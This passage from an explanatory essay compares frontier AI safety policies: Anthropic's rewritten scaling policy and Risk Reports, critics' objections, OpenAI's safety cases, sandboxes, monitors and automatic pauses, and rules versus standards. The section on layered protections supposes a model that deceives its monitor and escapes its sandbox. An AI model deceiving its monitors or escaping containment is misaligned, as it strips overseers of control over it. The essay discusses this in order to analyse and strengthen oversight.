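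Anthropic credited the old policy with some success. It had built better classifiers in order to comply, and other companies had adopted similar frameworks. But the policy's thresholds had a "zone of ambiguity" around them, and a single company might be unable to put the higher safety levels in place. RAND's top security standard, SL5, aims to stop the most capable state attackers, and RAND describes it as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

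It chose instead to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals against which it publicly grades itself. One goal is to develop a method of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme. The company calls the goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence than before.

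The report also revealed that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons, introduced in May 2025, did not run on conversations with its contractors until April 2026. The Next Web covered the gap in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had classified the models with great caution and put them on the heavier tier, but an important part of that tier was switched off for these users. According to rud.is, Anthropic worsened its earlier rating for non-novel weapons after finding the gap. A failure like this can change an assessment of risk, but it doesn't affect a model's capability level.

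According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned Anthropic's method in the autumn, as it had in its May review, but again affirmed that the risk was low. METR's agreement is reassuring about the models it reviewed. It is less reassuring about the next Risk Report, because a method that reaches the right answer for weak reasons may still give that answer when it is no longer right.

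A rating in words, such as "low", also leaves unclear how much risk a company accepts. Many people would call a one-in-10,000 chance low, but it is 100,000 times the limit on the probability of a catastrophic aircraft failure in an hour of flight.

### Critics of version 3.0

Mowshowitz was one of the sharpest critics of the rewrite. His *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that Anthropic now promises to make a strong argument for safety and also judges whether that argument is strong. A company that badly wants to release a model can usually convince itself that its argument is strong. He valued the old safety levels because they constrained Anthropic, or at least forced it to admit when it had not done what it promised.

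Mowshowitz also found no check that a model must pass before release. Risk Reports appear every three to six months, while new models were arriving about every two months. Anthropic promises to discuss how a new model changes its risk assessment when it releases the model, or within 30 days of realising that an internal model calls for such an update. Mowshowitz expects outside reviews to come too late to affect releases. Anthropic requires these reviews only in some circumstances, and said in February that none had yet arisen. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for a review of the August report but had not, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

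According to Mowshowitz, Dario Amodei has defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is a strong reason not to promise a particular security standard that may be impossible to meet, but a weaker reason to drop a required pre-release check, because Anthropic could keep the check and change what a model needs to pass it.

Mowshowitz concludes that the policy contains almost no meaningful commitments about releases. That conclusion depends on how much a public promise counts when the company can revise it. Anthropic still has to publish its reports and keeps ASL-3 protections for its models, but these duties do more to prevent it from hiding information than to restrict which models it can release.

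### OpenAI's safety cases and reviews

OpenAI has added case-by-case arguments without removing its thresholds. On 29 September 2026, it proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. They include tamper-proof records of what AI agents do, and automatic pauses when a monitor detects a dangerous action.

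OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI becomes complex in new ways as it becomes more capable. The guidelines did not cover a model's use inside or outside the company.

By 18 November, OpenAI had described reviews for those later stages too. During research, models train without live internet access, and OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring. As access widens, the company relies more on the model's good behaviour and on controls built into the product. At each stage, it asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's "capabilities and access", whereas a capability threshold does not take access into account.

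OpenAI also uses several layers of protection, so that one can catch what another misses. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail for the same reasons. If three layers each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and their failures are independent, only 0.1% get past all three. But if one weakness defeats all three layers in 5% of cases, at least 5% get through. A model that can deceive its monitor may well also be able to escape its sandbox. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models attack the research sandboxes, which is a good way to find such weaknesses, although it can miss some.

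### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. A driver can check a speed limit in advance, and a camera can record a breach. The duty of care suits fog and icy roads better, but someone has to judge afterwards whether the driver was careful enough. Capability thresholds with fixed safeguards work like speed limits, while Risk Reports and safety cases are closer to the duty of care.

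Outsiders can more easily notice when a company departs from a specific promise than from a promise to argue well. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not defined ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had changed the system in October 2024. It later added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4, though these lacked the detailed warning tests it had originally promised. But the episode also shows how easily a company can change a rule it wrote for itself.

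Anthropic has kept some fixed thresholds, and they are still useful to outsiders. In November, Ajeya Cotra argued that Anthropic seemed to have passed its threshold for AI research, which she could do only because the policy stated one.

Standards become easier to enforce when someone independent can judge the argument. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its findings without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. This partly answers Mowshowitz's complaint that the company assesses its own work. As CNA describes it, though, the arrangement does not give METR the right to stop a release.

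A developer could also use a rule as a minimum and a standard on top of it. A model above the threshold would always get the heavier tier, even if there were a persuasive argument for an exception. A model below it would get the lighter tier only if the developer had stated how much risk it would tolerate and shown that the tier kept the model within that limit, given the model's other abilities and expected users. This would add work to each release, but the developer could keep the argument short for models far below the threshold and focus on those just under it.
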